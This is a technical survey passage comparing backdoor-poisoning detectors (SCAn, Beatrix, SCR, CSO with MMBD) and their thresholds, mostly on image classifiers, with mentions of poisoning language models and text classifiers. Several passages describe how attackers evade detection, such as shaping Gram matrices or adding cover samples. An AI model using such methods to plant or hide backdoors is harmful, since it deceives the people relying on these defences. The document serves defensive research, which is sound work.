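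Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) report a third result for the same attack and dataset in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. They tested SCAn against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, running each test three times. For each attack, they tried to use the lowest poison ratio that still gave a high success rate. SCAn found none of the TaCT images on CIFAR-10 and all of them on GTSRB. It also found no poisoned images on either dataset for Adap-Blend or for Adap-Patch, a related attack whose trigger is a patch.

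For the remaining attacks on CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues report much better results than Yang and colleagues. SCAn found 100% of the BadNets images, 100% of the LC images and 98.0% of the SIG images, but it found none for these attacks in the newer comparison by Yang and colleagues. A much higher poison ratio is unlikely to explain the difference for BadNets, because such simple triggers work with very few poisoned images.

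A more likely explanation is that SCAn ran at a more sensitive setting. When Qi and colleagues ran it on unpoisoned data, it flagged 2.4% of the images in CIFAR-10 and 2.1% in GTSRB. The variation between runs is small enough that SCAn must have flagged clean images in all three runs on each dataset. With ten clean labels that differ only by chance, a threshold of e² would cause a false alarm in about one dataset in a hundred. Either SCAn used a lower threshold in these runs, or some clean classes are so varied that their anomaly indices exceed e² every time.

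In the three CIFAR-10 attacks where SCAn found 100% of the poison, it also wrongly flagged 1.5% to 1.9% of clean images, or roughly 750 to 950. In the five where it found 87.7% to 98.0% of the poison, it flagged no clean images.

These results are consistent with a split that sometimes stays in the gap between the groups and sometimes drifts into the clean images. A split in the gap misses a few poisoned images but flags no clean ones, while a drifted split catches all the poisoned images along with hundreds of clean ones. In the worked example, a drifted split gave an index of only about 2, so SCAn would have reported the label only if its threshold was low or the clean labels were unusually uniform. False alarms in other labels could also account for the extra clean images.

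In the three attacks that SCAn missed on CIFAR-10, it still flagged between 1.6% and 2.0% of clean images, apparently because it identified the wrong labels as poisoned. A user would have concluded correctly, but by accident, that the dataset was poisoned. Deleting the flagged images would then have removed clean images and left the poisoned ones in place.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, report another combination, good detection of labels but poor sorting of images. Their tests do not have a low π. They added 400 poisoned images to one of 20 ImageNet classes of 800 images each, which gives a poison ratio of 2.4% and a π of 33%. On GTSRB they added 800 poisoned images, the same number as Tang and colleagues. The ranges in the table cover three attacks, including TaCT.

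| SCAn's result | ImageNet subset | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned labels flagged | 83% to 100% | 96.7% to 100% |
| Clean labels flagged | 4.2% to 6.8% | 4.8% to 5.9% |
| Poisoned images flagged in the target label | 64.8% to 65.8% | 33.1% to 35.0% |
| Clean images flagged in the target label | 32.6% to 34.5% | 51.5% to 52.2% |

For TaCT on GTSRB, flagging 4.8% of clean labels means about two false alarms per model. Tang and colleagues flagged only 0.15% and caught nearly the same share of target labels. If the indices were normally distributed, a threshold of about 2 would flag about 5% of clean labels, so a lower threshold could explain this part of the disagreement.

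No threshold can explain how SCAn sorted the images. On GTSRB, SCAn flagged a smaller share of the poisoned images than of the clean ones. Reversing the flags would help only a little, because SCAn would then flag about 67% of the poisoned images and 48% of the clean ones.

Weak separation may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to separate known poisoned images from clean ones, using representations from a backdoored GTSRB network. Its accuracy was only 68% to 77%. For two normal groups of equal size, 77% corresponds to a Δ of about 1.5. The poisoned label would then score at most 0.55 per image, which is below the clean baseline, and the split would divide the clean images. That fits the poor sorting but makes it surprising that SCAn flagged nearly all the poisoned labels.

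Class size may explain the detection on the ImageNet subset, where every clean class had 800 images and the target label had 1,200. If the program computed $J$ as a sum, the target label would score about 50% higher than the clean classes even if its images formed a single group. The clean classes' equal sizes would also keep the MAD small, so SCAn could have flagged the label because of its size. This explanation doesn't work for GTSRB, where the clean classes already differ widely in size.

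### Whether the missed attacks still work

A missed attack matters only if the backdoor works. All 13 missed attacks in the comparison by Yang and colleagues worked, because the comparison included only attacks with a success rate above 80%. The table therefore leaves out weaker attacks, whether or not SCAn would have caught them.

Qi and colleagues removed the images that SCAn flagged and retrained the model from scratch. For the three attacks that SCAn missed on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell only slightly, from 99.6% to 98.0% for TaCT, from 100% to 99.6% for Adap-Patch and from 84.8% to 81.6% for Adap-Blend. For the eight attacks that SCAn detected, the rate after retraining was below 10%.

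Removing most of the poisoned images does not always stop an attack. On GTSRB, SCAn removed 95.5% of the images poisoned with a blended trigger, but the retrained model still assigned 37.0% of triggered images to the target label. At a poison ratio of 1%, the remaining 4.5% would be about 18 images. But for WaNet on CIFAR-10, removing 87.7% of the poisoned images reduced the attack's success rate from 93.9% to 2.0%. The number of poisoned images that must be removed to stop an attack evidently depends on the trigger.

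The minimum number of poisoned images an attack needs also varies. Qi and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 two attacks with subtle triggers stopped working below ratios of 1% and 2%, or 500 and 1,000 images. Wang and colleagues argue that defenders can worry less about low ratios because attacks weaken there. With poisoned images at 5% of the clean ones, success rates fell to 65% on their ImageNet subset and 80% on GTSRB. But an attacker may well be satisfied with 80%, and other triggers need far fewer poisoned images. Tang and colleagues' attack succeeded on more than 99% of triggered source images with 200 poisoned images in GTSRB, a ratio of 0.5%.

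Lin and colleagues provide evidence that even fewer poisoned images can be enough. They trained models on random subsets of a CIFAR-10 training set that contained 50 poisoned images, and recorded how strongly each model assigned a triggered test image to the target label. Discarding up to half of the training data made no difference, although only 25 poisoned images remained on average at that point. The effect disappeared somewhere between there and a tenth of the data, where an average of 5 remained. This experiment followed individual test images, so it doesn't give an overall success rate. In a smaller test with 1,000 handwritten digits and a simple linear model, ten poisoned digits gave a success rate of 65.7%.

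These results suggest that the number of poisoned samples may matter more to an attacker than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison language models of different sizes, even though the larger models had far more clean training data.

If the same held for labelled data, larger datasets would make poison harder for SCAn to detect. In the worked example, with Δ at 5, the best split isolates the poison only if π is above about 4%. An attack that adds 250 relabelled samples to a label with 5,000 clean ones gives a π of 4.8%, which is high enough. With 50,000 clean samples, the same attack gives a π of only 0.5%, and the best split would run through the clean samples instead.

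Researchers can't use SCAn to test this prediction on the documents that language models learn from, because free text has no fixed set of labels. The model learns to predict each next word, so there are no class scores from which to compute a median and a MAD. A defender could group documents by source or topic instead, but the poisoned documents might then be spread over many groups rather than gathered under one target label. Even labelled text can have too few classes. Lin and colleagues also poisoned a million book reviews labelled as positive or negative, and with only two labels SCAn's index is always 0.674.

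## Detectors that replace the statistic and keep the index

A label's anomaly index is the distance between its score and the typical label's score, divided by the spread of scores across labels. A detector can raise a poisoned label's index by separating the label's clean and poisoned samples more clearly, by lowering the scores of clean labels, or by making those scores more alike. All three approaches appear in detectors published since SCAn, most of which still rank labels using the median and MAD.

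### Beatrix and the correlations between features

Ma and colleagues designed their detector, Beatrix, for sample-specific triggers, which can leave clean and poisoned images with nearly the same mean representation. Beatrix measures which features occur together as well as how strong each feature is.

A convolutional layer has $n$ channels, and each channel responds to one feature at $m$ positions in the image. If $v$ is the $n \times m$ matrix of these activations, the Gram matrix is

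$$G = vv^\top .$$

The entry for two channels is large when both respond strongly at the same positions. Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. In a clean image, the first channel responds at the first position and the second channel at the second. In a poisoned image, both respond at the first position. Each channel averages 0.5 in both images, so a detector that uses the averages sees no difference, but the Gram matrices differ:

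$$G_{\text{clean}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_{\text{poisoned}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Beatrix also computes higher-order versions, $G^p = (v^p v^{p\top})^{1/p}$, in which raising the activations to the power $p$ gives strong responses more weight. Ma and colleagues found little benefit beyond the fourth order. A layer with 512 channels gives 131,328 distinct entries per order, far too many for estimating a covariance matrix from 30 clean images per class, so Beatrix treats each entry separately:

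1. For each class and each entry, compute the median and MAD over the clean images, and take the range within 10 MADs of the median as normal.
2. Score each image by how far its entries fall outside these ranges, averaged over all entries.
3. Mark the images whose score exceeds a level set from clean images, for example the level that 95% of clean images stay below.
4. Within each label, measure how much the marked images differ from the unmarked ones.
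5. Compare this difference across labels using the median and MAD.

For step 4, Beatrix uses a regularised version of the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel two-sample statistic:

$$R_t = \lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2 - \lambda_P \lVert \mu_P \rVert^2 - \lambda_Q \lVert \mu_Q \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ are the averages of the two groups after a kernel function maps each image into a much larger space. Its coordinates include products and powers of the original features, so two groups with the same ordinary mean can still have different averages there. The two penalty terms make the statistic more reliable when the groups are small or unequal.

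In its last step, Beatrix computes SCAn's index with $R$ in place of $J$ and flags a label when the index is at least $e^2$. Ma and colleagues also adopt SCAn's claimed confidence of $1 - 10^{-9}$, arguing that $R_t$ is approximately normal in large samples. Even if it is, a MAD computed from few labels is still unreliable.

The table compares the two detectors on whole datasets. The counts follow from the published recall and precision.

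| Trigger and dataset | Target labels | Found by Beatrix | False alarms, Beatrix | Found by SCAn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-specific, GTSRB | 43 | 41 | 6 | 19 |
| Sample-specific, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Sample-specific and invisible, ImageNet | 20 | 17 | 0 | 8 |
| Universal, GTSRB | 172 | 168 | 7 | 165 |
| Universal, CIFAR-10 | 40 | 38 | 4 | 37 |

Beatrix is much better than SCAn at finding sample-specific triggers and about equal to it on universal ones. On CIFAR-10 it raised six false alarms among 450 clean labels, a rate of 1.3%. Random noise alone would produce a rate of about 0.1% with ten labels, so the clean labels must differ from one another in other ways too, and $e^2$ is still not a reliable threshold with the new statistic.

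In an ablation, Ma and colleagues kept the Gram matrices but replaced the kernel statistic with the Mahalanobis distance, on which $J$ is based. Beatrix then found only one of the ten target labels on CIFAR-10, down from all ten, and 33 of the 43 on GTSRB. The Gram matrices alone were therefore not enough. CIFAR-10 had only ten models, so the exact size of the effect there is uncertain, but the drop is too large to be chance.

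### How the poisoned share affects Beatrix

Ma and colleagues varied Beatrix's clean reference set but did not test the detector at decreasing poison ratios. They found that eight clean images per class were enough to identify the target label, as were 30 images with triggers in up to five of them.

The poisoned share still affects $R_t$, even though the formula has no factor $\pi(1-\pi)$, because the marked group also contains clean images. If Beatrix marks 5% of a label's 5,000 clean images, the group contains 250 clean images. Adding 500 poisoned images makes the group two-thirds poisoned, while adding 50 makes it one-sixth poisoned.

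If the marked clean images otherwise resemble the unmarked ones, the squared distance between the groups is proportional to the square of the poisoned share of the marked group. Going from 500 to 50 poisoned images then reduces the squared distance by a factor of 16, while $\pi(1-\pi)$ falls by a factor of about 8. If Beatrix marked only 1% of clean images and still marked all the poisoned ones, the squared distance would fall by a factor of 3.3. Beatrix improves the separation between the groups, but a low π can still hide the poisoned label. How low π must be depends on the cut-off for individual images.

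The score for an individual image does not have this problem, because Beatrix compares the image only with clean ones. This score also works when there are too few labels for an index. Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on a classifier that sorts comments into toxic and non-toxic, and reported results only for individual comments. At an FPR of 5%, Beatrix caught 89.8% of comments in which the attacker had swapped letters for look-alike characters, and 75.2% of those with a computer-generated sentence as the trigger.

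Yang and colleagues report results for Beatrix at lower poison ratios. On average, Beatrix found 81.2% of poisoned images over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, but only 37.4% over nine attacks on CIFAR-100. For BPP, an attack that reduces color depth, it found 98.4% of poisoned images on CIFAR-10, where π was 9%, and 2.6% on CIFAR-100, where π was 50%. A low π therefore cannot explain Beatrix's failure on BPP on CIFAR-100. SCAn's results on the same attack show the reverse pattern.

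These figures apparently don't test Beatrix's label index. Beatrix flagged between 3.2% and 4.2% of clean images in every CIFAR-100 test. If the index had limited the flags to one of the 100 labels, that share could not have been much above 1%.

The index also fails when the attacker poisons every label. In one test by Ma and colleagues, the target for each class was the next class. No label stood out, but most values of $R_t$ were much larger than those of clean labels in other models. The statistic still contained evidence of poisoning, but the index lost it by comparing the labels only with each other.

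An attacker who controls training can also make the Gram matrices of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, a moderate version of this attack reduced the share of triggered images that Beatrix caught from 87.2% to 51.7%, at a 1% false positive rate. The model's ordinary accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 89.8%, and 94.6% of triggered images still received the target label. A stronger version reduced the share caught to 14.0% but also lowered ordinary accuracy to 69.5%, which a user would probably notice.

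### Training the model to separate the poison

Another approach keeps the detector and changes the model that supplies the representations. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, began by measuring how much worse detectors perform when an attack is weak. They reduced the poison ratio from 5% to 1%, or halved the strength of a blended trigger, and ran activation clustering and SCAn. The average AUC fell from about 0.98 to about 0.7. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so the drop shows that weak attacks leave these detectors with less signal, at least for ranking images.

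Their next measurement is relevant to whether the separation Δ shrinks as the amount of poison decreases. They added the trigger to clean images and recorded how much each unit's activation changed. The most affected units changed less at lower poison ratios. Across several attacks and detectors on CIFAR-10, at ratios of 0.5%, 1% and 5%, the change in the two most affected units had a correlation of 0.71 with AUC. This change is in raw activation and is not scaled by within-class spread, so it is not Δ itself, but the result is consistent with the earlier estimate from the models trained on 20 and 50 poisoned images.

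To strengthen the trigger's effect, Zhang and colleagues trained the model with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights $\theta$. SAM looks for the small change in the weights that raises the loss most, and lowers the loss there:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} \; L(\theta + \epsilon).$$

In their experiments, this made the most trigger-sensitive units respond more strongly to the trigger and other units respond less. It also made the representations of clean images vary more within a class, so they rescaled the representations by the covariance of clean images before running a detector. The true positive rate for poisoned images rose by an average of 34 percentage points.

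In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, SAM raised Beatrix's average TPR by 31 points on CIFAR-100 and 24 on Tiny ImageNet, but by only 2 on CIFAR-10. Some results got worse, such as the TPR for the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, which fell from 96.2% to 72.8%. SAM can increase Δ, but a small poisoned share remains a disadvantage for a detector based on $J$.

### SCR: subtracting what clean images can explain

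Yang and colleagues' own detector, SCR (Semantic Counterfactual Residualization), tries to remove ordinary variation before looking for a second group. It reconstructs each image's representation $h_i$ from the representations $h^r_j$ of clean reference images in the same class, choosing weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that minimise

$$\Big\lVert h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h^r_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha_i \rVert^2, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1 .$$

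The constraints make the reconstruction a weighted average of clean images, and the term with $\lambda$ discourages it from relying on only a few of them. SCR keeps the residual, the part that the reconstruction does not explain:

$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h^r_j .$$

Suppose representations have two coordinates, and a class has two clean references, a dark image at (0, 0) and a bright one at (10, 0). A poisoned image lies at (7, 5). With $\lambda = 0$, the best weights are 0.3 and 0.7, which reconstruct it as (7, 0). The residual is (0, 5), which keeps the trigger's shift without the brightness. Subtracting the class mean of (5, 0) would instead leave (2, 5), which still includes some brightness. For a clean image at (9, 0), SCR leaves a residual of zero, while subtracting the mean leaves (4, 0), almost as large as the trigger's shift.

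SCR could also remove part of the trigger's shift if some mixture of clean images happened to resemble that shift. This risk is limited because mixtures of 30 references can vary in at most 29 directions, out of several hundred or more.

For each label $c$, SCR then fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the residuals,

$$p(r \mid c) = (1-\pi_c)\, \mathcal{N}(r; 0, I) + \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(r; u_c, I),$$

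where $\pi_c$ is the estimated share of the second group and $u_c$ is its shift. The first group is fixed at zero, where well-reconstructed clean images should lie. The label's score is the length of the shift, adjusted for the number of dimensions $d$:

$$U_c = \frac{\lVert u_c \rVert}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad Z_c = \frac{U_c - \mathrm{median}(U)}{\max\{\mathrm{MAD}(U), \epsilon\}} .$$

If $Z_c$ exceeds 10 for a label, SCR flags that label's images whose residuals extend past a cut-off in the direction of $u_c$. It sets the cut-off from the clean references.

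SCR's label rule is closer to SCAn's than it looks. SCR omits the factor 1.4826, so its threshold of 10 is equivalent to 6.7 on SCAn's scale, slightly below SCAn's threshold of $e^2$. SCR improves on SCAn's rule by considering only labels above the median and by including a small constant $\epsilon$, which, if large enough, keeps the index from becoming very large when the MAD is close to zero.

### Which quantities SCR improves

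SCR mainly improves the baseline and the spread across labels. SCAn can always improve the fit to a clean label by splitting it into two groups. SCR fixes its first group at zero and lets an image belong partly to both groups, so a second group would improve the fit very little if clean residuals were standard normal. Real residuals are less regular, and SCR finds shifts in clean labels too, but these shifts are evidently similar enough for a poisoned label to stand out.

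Yang and colleagues tested SCR's reconstruction step by replacing it with simpler ones and leaving the rest unchanged. The table gives the average TPR for poisoned images.

| What SCR subtracts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best mixture of clean references | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Mean of the class's clean references | 90.5% | 77.5% | 44.4% |
| Mean of the five closest references | 80.1% | 88.4% | 65.6% |
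| Closest reference | 18.1% | 0% | 0% |

Subtracting the class mean moves all images of a label by the same amount, so it changes neither the distance between clean and poisoned images nor the ordinary variation. The drop to 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet therefore shows how much SCR gains from removing that variation.

The 44.4% figure also suggests that the loss occurs at the threshold. Yang and colleagues tested nine attacks on Tiny ImageNet, and SCR would average four-ninths, or 44.4%, if it found all the poison in four attacks and none in the other five because their target labels never passed the threshold. The evidence is clearer for the version that uses the closest reference, which flagged no images, poisoned or clean, on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. Apparently no label exceeded the threshold in any of those tests. Subtracting a single reference adds that reference's own variation to the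 residual.

The direction of the residual matters too. When Yang and colleagues ranked images in the flagged labels by residual length alone, the average TPR fell to 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and 16.0% on CIFAR-100. Many clean images have long residuals because 30 references cannot represent everything a class contains, but those residuals point in different directions.

The poisoned share affects SCR's score less than it affects $J$. If the mixture separates the poisoned images from the clean ones, $u_c$ is roughly the distance between their residuals, and halving the number of poisoned images barely changes it. But the mixture may not separate them, because the fitting procedure selects the second group that best explains the residuals of the whole label, and a few poisoned images have little influence on that fit. If a class contains a larger natural group that the references don't cover, such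 as baby photographs among pictures of adults, the second group may capture that group instead.

### SCR's results and their limits

With 30 clean references per class, SCR reached these averages over all the attacks on each dataset:

| Dataset | Attacks | Average TPR (images) | Average FPR (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 99.71% | 1.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 99.87% | 0.43% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 99.81% | 0.23% |

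SCR detected at least 98.2% of the poisoned images in every test, including the 13 where SCAn failed to identify the target label. It flagged no labels in the unpoisoned versions of the three datasets. Results were similar with three other network architectures. Using fewer than 30 references per class reduced the TPR, while using more than 30 mainly reduced the FPR.

After Yang and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained the model, the attack success rate averaged below 1% on all three datasets. Removing the same number of randomly chosen images from each class left the rate between 60% and 94%.

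Even with a low FPR, SCR can discard a considerable share of the target label's clean images. An FPR of 1.96% on CIFAR-10 means about 970 clean images. If they all come from the target label, SCR discards roughly a fifth of that label's 5,000 clean images. For TaCT, where the FPR was 5.94%, the same calculation gives 58%. This loss somewhat lowers the retrained model's accuracy on the target class, which averaged 92.95%, compared with 95.26% when Yang and colleagues removed exactly the poisoned images. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the drop was 2 to 4 percentage points.

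These results come from Yang and colleagues, and nobody seems to have reproduced them independently. They cover only attacks with a single target label, and Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work. Since SCR compares labels by median and MAD, several poisoned labels could hide one another, as they do with SCAn.

The tests also don't include a very small poisoned share. Most poison ratios were 1% or 5%, but π was never below 9%. An attack with 50 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 class, where π is about 1%, would be a much harder test of whether the mixture can find the poison.

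### Removing a class's own features

Another kind of detector inspects the trained model and does not need the training data. MMBD, for example, searches for an artificial input that gives a class the largest possible margin, which is the model's score for that class minus its highest score for any other. A poisoned model often overfits to the trigger, so the target class should have an unusually large margin, but a clean class with very distinctive features can also have one. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* proposes class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which lowers the margins of clean classes by restricting the search to inputs that do not use the class's own features.

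The paper motivates this with a linear classifier, which scores class $k$ by multiplying the input $y$ by a weight vector $w_k$. Training builds $w_k$ from the examples in the class, and for the target class it adds a part from the poison. With no other restriction, the highest score an input of length 1 can reach is the length of $w_k$.

Suppose a clean class has the weights (6, 0) and the target class has (4, 3), where the 4 comes from its clean images and the 3 from the trigger. The highest score is 6 for the clean class and 5 for the target class, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the input must be perpendicular to the clean images of the class, only the second coordinate remains, and the clean class scores 0 while the target class scores 3.

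In a deep network, CSO approximates this with about ten clean images per class. It first learns which features the network needs to recognise each class. It then adds a penalty to the search, so that for a suspected target $t$ the detector minimises

$$-\Big[g_t(z) - \max_{k \ne t} g_k(z)\Big] + \lambda\, C_t(z) .$$

The bracketed term is the margin for the input $z$. The penalty $C_t(z)$ is the average cosine similarity between the features of $z$ and the class's own features, with negative values counted as zero.

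The main tests use the lowest poison ratio at which each attack still had a high success rate, usually about 90%. The table shows how often MMBD detected the attack and identified the correct target class on CIFAR-10, with and without CSO. Each figure at the lower ratio comes from ten models, with five runs per model.

| Attack | Lower ratio | MMBD | MMBD with CSO | MMBD at 10% | MMBD with CSO at 10% |
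|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.1% | 82% | 92% | – | – |
| BPP | 1% | 0% | 36% | 66% | 88% |
| WaNet | 5% | 90% | 88% | 98% | 96% |
| Input-aware | 5% | 76% | 84% | 88% | 96% |
| Label-consistent (LC) | 5% | 30% | 76% | 78% | 100% |

The most striking result is for BadNets, where a poisoning ratio of 0.1% is only 50 images, too few for SCAn's split to isolate. CSO avoids this problem because it relies on the trigger's effect on the model rather than on finding the poisoned images among the clean ones. That effect was strong even at this ratio, with the attack succeeding on 99.9% of triggered images.

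CSO also reduced false alarms. MMBD flagged 14% of clean CIFAR-10 models without CSO and 4% with it. MMBD with CSO still flagged 14% of clean models on GTSRB and 12% on a 40-class subset of Tiny ImageNet.

The amount of poison still limits these detectors, as the results for BPP show. The label-consistent attack is a special case because it is a clean-label attack, so poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 means poisoning the whole target class.

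BPP also shows a limit of removing class features. If a trigger produces features that resemble the target class's own, the penalty suppresses part of the evidence for the backdoor as well. Of the eight attacks examined in the paper, BPP produced triggered images whose features were most similar to those of the target class, with a similarity of 0.63 in a late layer, compared with 0.32 for BadNets.

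Cover samples weaken the evidence further. The table gives results for a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 with one source class, 50 poisoned images and an increasing number of cover images.

| Cover images | Attack success rate | Other classes' triggered images sent to the target | Attacks detected by MMBD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 54% | 96% |
| 25 | 94% | 29% | 76% |
| 50 | 92% | 25% | 70% |
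| 100 | 87% | 12% | 62% |
| 150 | 89% | 12% | 46% |

The poison ratio is the same in every row and the attack remains effective, but detection falls by half. An attacker can therefore evade the detector without using less poison.

CSO can also improve Neural Cleanse, which does use the median and MAD. On CIFAR-10, it raised Neural Cleanse's detection rate for WaNet at 5% from 26% to 54%. But the modified version kept Neural Cleanse's other settings and falsely flagged 30% of clean models, compared with 28% before. Removing class features helped it find triggers but did not make its outlier rule more reliable.

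In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the method to language models that classify text. They poisoned a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, using a poisoning rate of 0.5% and the trigger "Tell me seriously." They ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews toward "positive". The top tokens were ordinary words of praise such as "Effective", and "seriously" came 830th. When they penalized tokens that resemble genuinely positive reviews, "seriously" rose to second.

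## Other ways to set the threshold, and what they cost

Lowering the threshold is the simplest way to catch more weak attacks. In the worked example, where a class has 5,000 clean images and Δ is 5, it takes about 278 poisoned images for the label's anomaly index to exceed SCAn's threshold of e². If the split always separated the poisoned images from the clean ones, a threshold of 3 would reduce that number to 200. A threshold of zero, which every label above the median exceeds, would still require 148.

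In practice, when the label has fewer than about 215 poisoned images, the split puts clean images in both groups, though the poison still raises the label's score. A threshold of 3 would therefore flag the label even if only about 140 of its images were poisoned, but the suspicious group would also contain more than 1,600 clean ones.

With 215 poisoned images, the index is about 3.9, so lowering the threshold from e² to 4 would detect nearly all the attacks whose poisoned images the split can isolate. A still lower threshold would flag more poisoned labels, but the defender would need another method to find the poisoned images in them.

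### False alarms and the number of labels

A lower threshold also flags more clean labels. The table shows how often a clean dataset would have at least one flagged label if the indices were independent and normally distributed. The second column assumes a perfect split.

| Threshold | Poisoned images needed | Clean 10-label datasets flagged | Clean 1,000-label datasets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
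| 2 | 182 | 37% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 200 | 2.7% | 93% |
| 4 | 217 | 0.06% | 6% |
| e² | 278 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Each label adds another chance of a false alarm, so a threshold of 3 might be tolerable for ten labels but would be useless for 1,000. To limit false alarms to 1% of clean datasets, the threshold would have to be 3.3 for ten labels and 4.4 for 1,000.

However, the MAD is unreliable with few labels, so even a threshold of e² flags just under 1% of clean 10-label datasets. A threshold of 3 would flag several times the 2.7% in the table. With 1,000 labels, the MAD is accurate to within a few percent, and a threshold of about 4.5 is enough to limit flags to 1% of clean datasets. A dataset with ten labels therefore needs a higher threshold than one with 1,000, the reverse of the pattern in the table. On this calculation, e² is about right for CIFAR-10 and much stricter than necessary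 for ImageNet.

Real differences between clean classes would add false alarms. SCAn splits a clean label roughly in half, so a defender who deletes the smaller group after a false alarm on CIFAR-10 loses up to 2,500 good images from one class.

### The constants 2, e² and 10

The thresholds of Neural Cleanse (2), SCAn (e²) and SCR (10) don't depend on the number of labels. The first two have stated confidence levels that assume the index is normally distributed. Yang and colleagues present 10 as a sensitivity setting and give no error rate for it.

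The same threshold can also produce very different numbers of false alarms when applied to different statistics. *CLIP-Inspector* compares three detectors at a threshold of 2 on the same 50 models, 10 clean and 40 backdoored. Among 2,220 candidate classes, its own method raised 3 false alarms, Pixel Backdoor raised 55, and Neural Cleanse raised 140.

The method flagged only one of the ten clean models, which is surprising because most of the models had 50 candidate classes. If clean scores were normally distributed, about two-thirds of clean models would have at least one class above 2. In a separate test against an adaptive attacker, the method ignored a high score when the reconstructed trigger worked on fewer than half of the images. A condition like this could prevent many false alarms that the threshold alone would allow.

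### SCR without its label threshold

SCR applies one threshold to labels and another to the images in flagged labels. To measure what the label threshold contributes, Yang and colleagues removed it, so SCR checked the images of every label. The table gives the average rates for images.

| Dataset | TPR with label threshold | TPR without | FPR with label threshold | FPR without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
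| CIFAR-10 | 99.71% | 99.81% | 1.96% | 47.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.87% | 99.87% | 0.43% | 56.22% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.81% | 99.81% | 0.23% | 63.03% |

The second threshold should have kept the FPR near 1%. SCR projects the residuals of a label's $m$ clean references onto the suspected direction of the poison and computes their mean $\bar s$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$. It then flags images that score above

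$$\tau = \bar s + t_{0.99,\,m-1}\;\hat\sigma\,\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{m}},$$

where $t_{0.99,\,m-1}$ is the 99th percentile of Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in estimates from small samples. With 30 references, the limit is 2.50 standard deviations above the mean. If the references and the clean training images followed the same normal distribution along that direction, 1% of the clean images would exceed it.

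According to Yang and colleagues, the excess arises because SCR fits the direction to the training images and not to the references, so the training images extend further along it. A defender could avoid this bias by fitting the direction to half of a label's images, scoring the other half, and then swapping the halves.

The label threshold limits the problem to a few labels but doesn't solve it. If all the clean images that SCR flags on CIFAR-100 carry the target label, SCR discards about 42% of that label's clean images instead of the intended 1%.

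For TaCT on Tiny ImageNet, the FPR of 0.56% corresponds to about 560 clean images, more than the 500 in the target label. SCR must therefore have flagged images in at least one other label in some runs. Cover samples may have caused this, because they put the trigger into other labels.

Removing the label threshold hardly changed the TPR, so the threshold caused almost no misses in these tests. If π were below 9%, the lowest value tested, the target label might not pass the threshold, and SCR would then keep all of that label's images.

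### Limits taken from clean images

Beatrix sets its limit for individual images at a percentile of clean scores, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, Beatrix with sharpness-aware training flagged between 5.00% and 5.07% of clean images in all 30 tests, in line with the 5% expected from a 95% limit. Its TPR ranged from 17.6%, for TaCT on CIFAR-100, to 100%.

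The number of clean images limits how low the false positive rate (FPR) can go. With 30 clean images, a new clean image has a 1 in 31 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so even a threshold set at the highest clean score has an expected FPR of 3.2%. To reach 1% with 30 images, SCR has to assume a normal distribution.

An average rate is also no guarantee for a particular set of clean images, whose scores may happen to be unusually low. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule with that guarantee. It applies to inputs that arrive after training, when the defender has the model but not the training data.

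The defender chooses a maximum FPR $\alpha$ and an acceptable probability $\delta$ that the true rate is higher. The rule sets the limit $\lambda$ so that the share of the $n$ clean scores at or below it is

$$\hat F(\lambda) = 1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The square root is a safety margin for sampling error. With the default 1,000 clean images and a $\delta$ of 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the defender must set the limit at the 99.3rd percentile of the clean scores instead of the 95th to guarantee an FPR of at most 5%.

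Because of the margin, the rule also can't guarantee a rate below 4.3% with 1,000 images. At that point the limit has reached the highest clean score and can't rise further. A more direct calculation gives a much better guarantee for the same limit. If a share $\alpha$ of clean images score above some level, the chance that all $n$ clean scores fall below it is $(1-\alpha)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $\alpha$ gives the last column of the table.

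| Clean images | Lowest FPR the rule can guarantee | Lowest FPR by the direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 4.3% | 0.3% |

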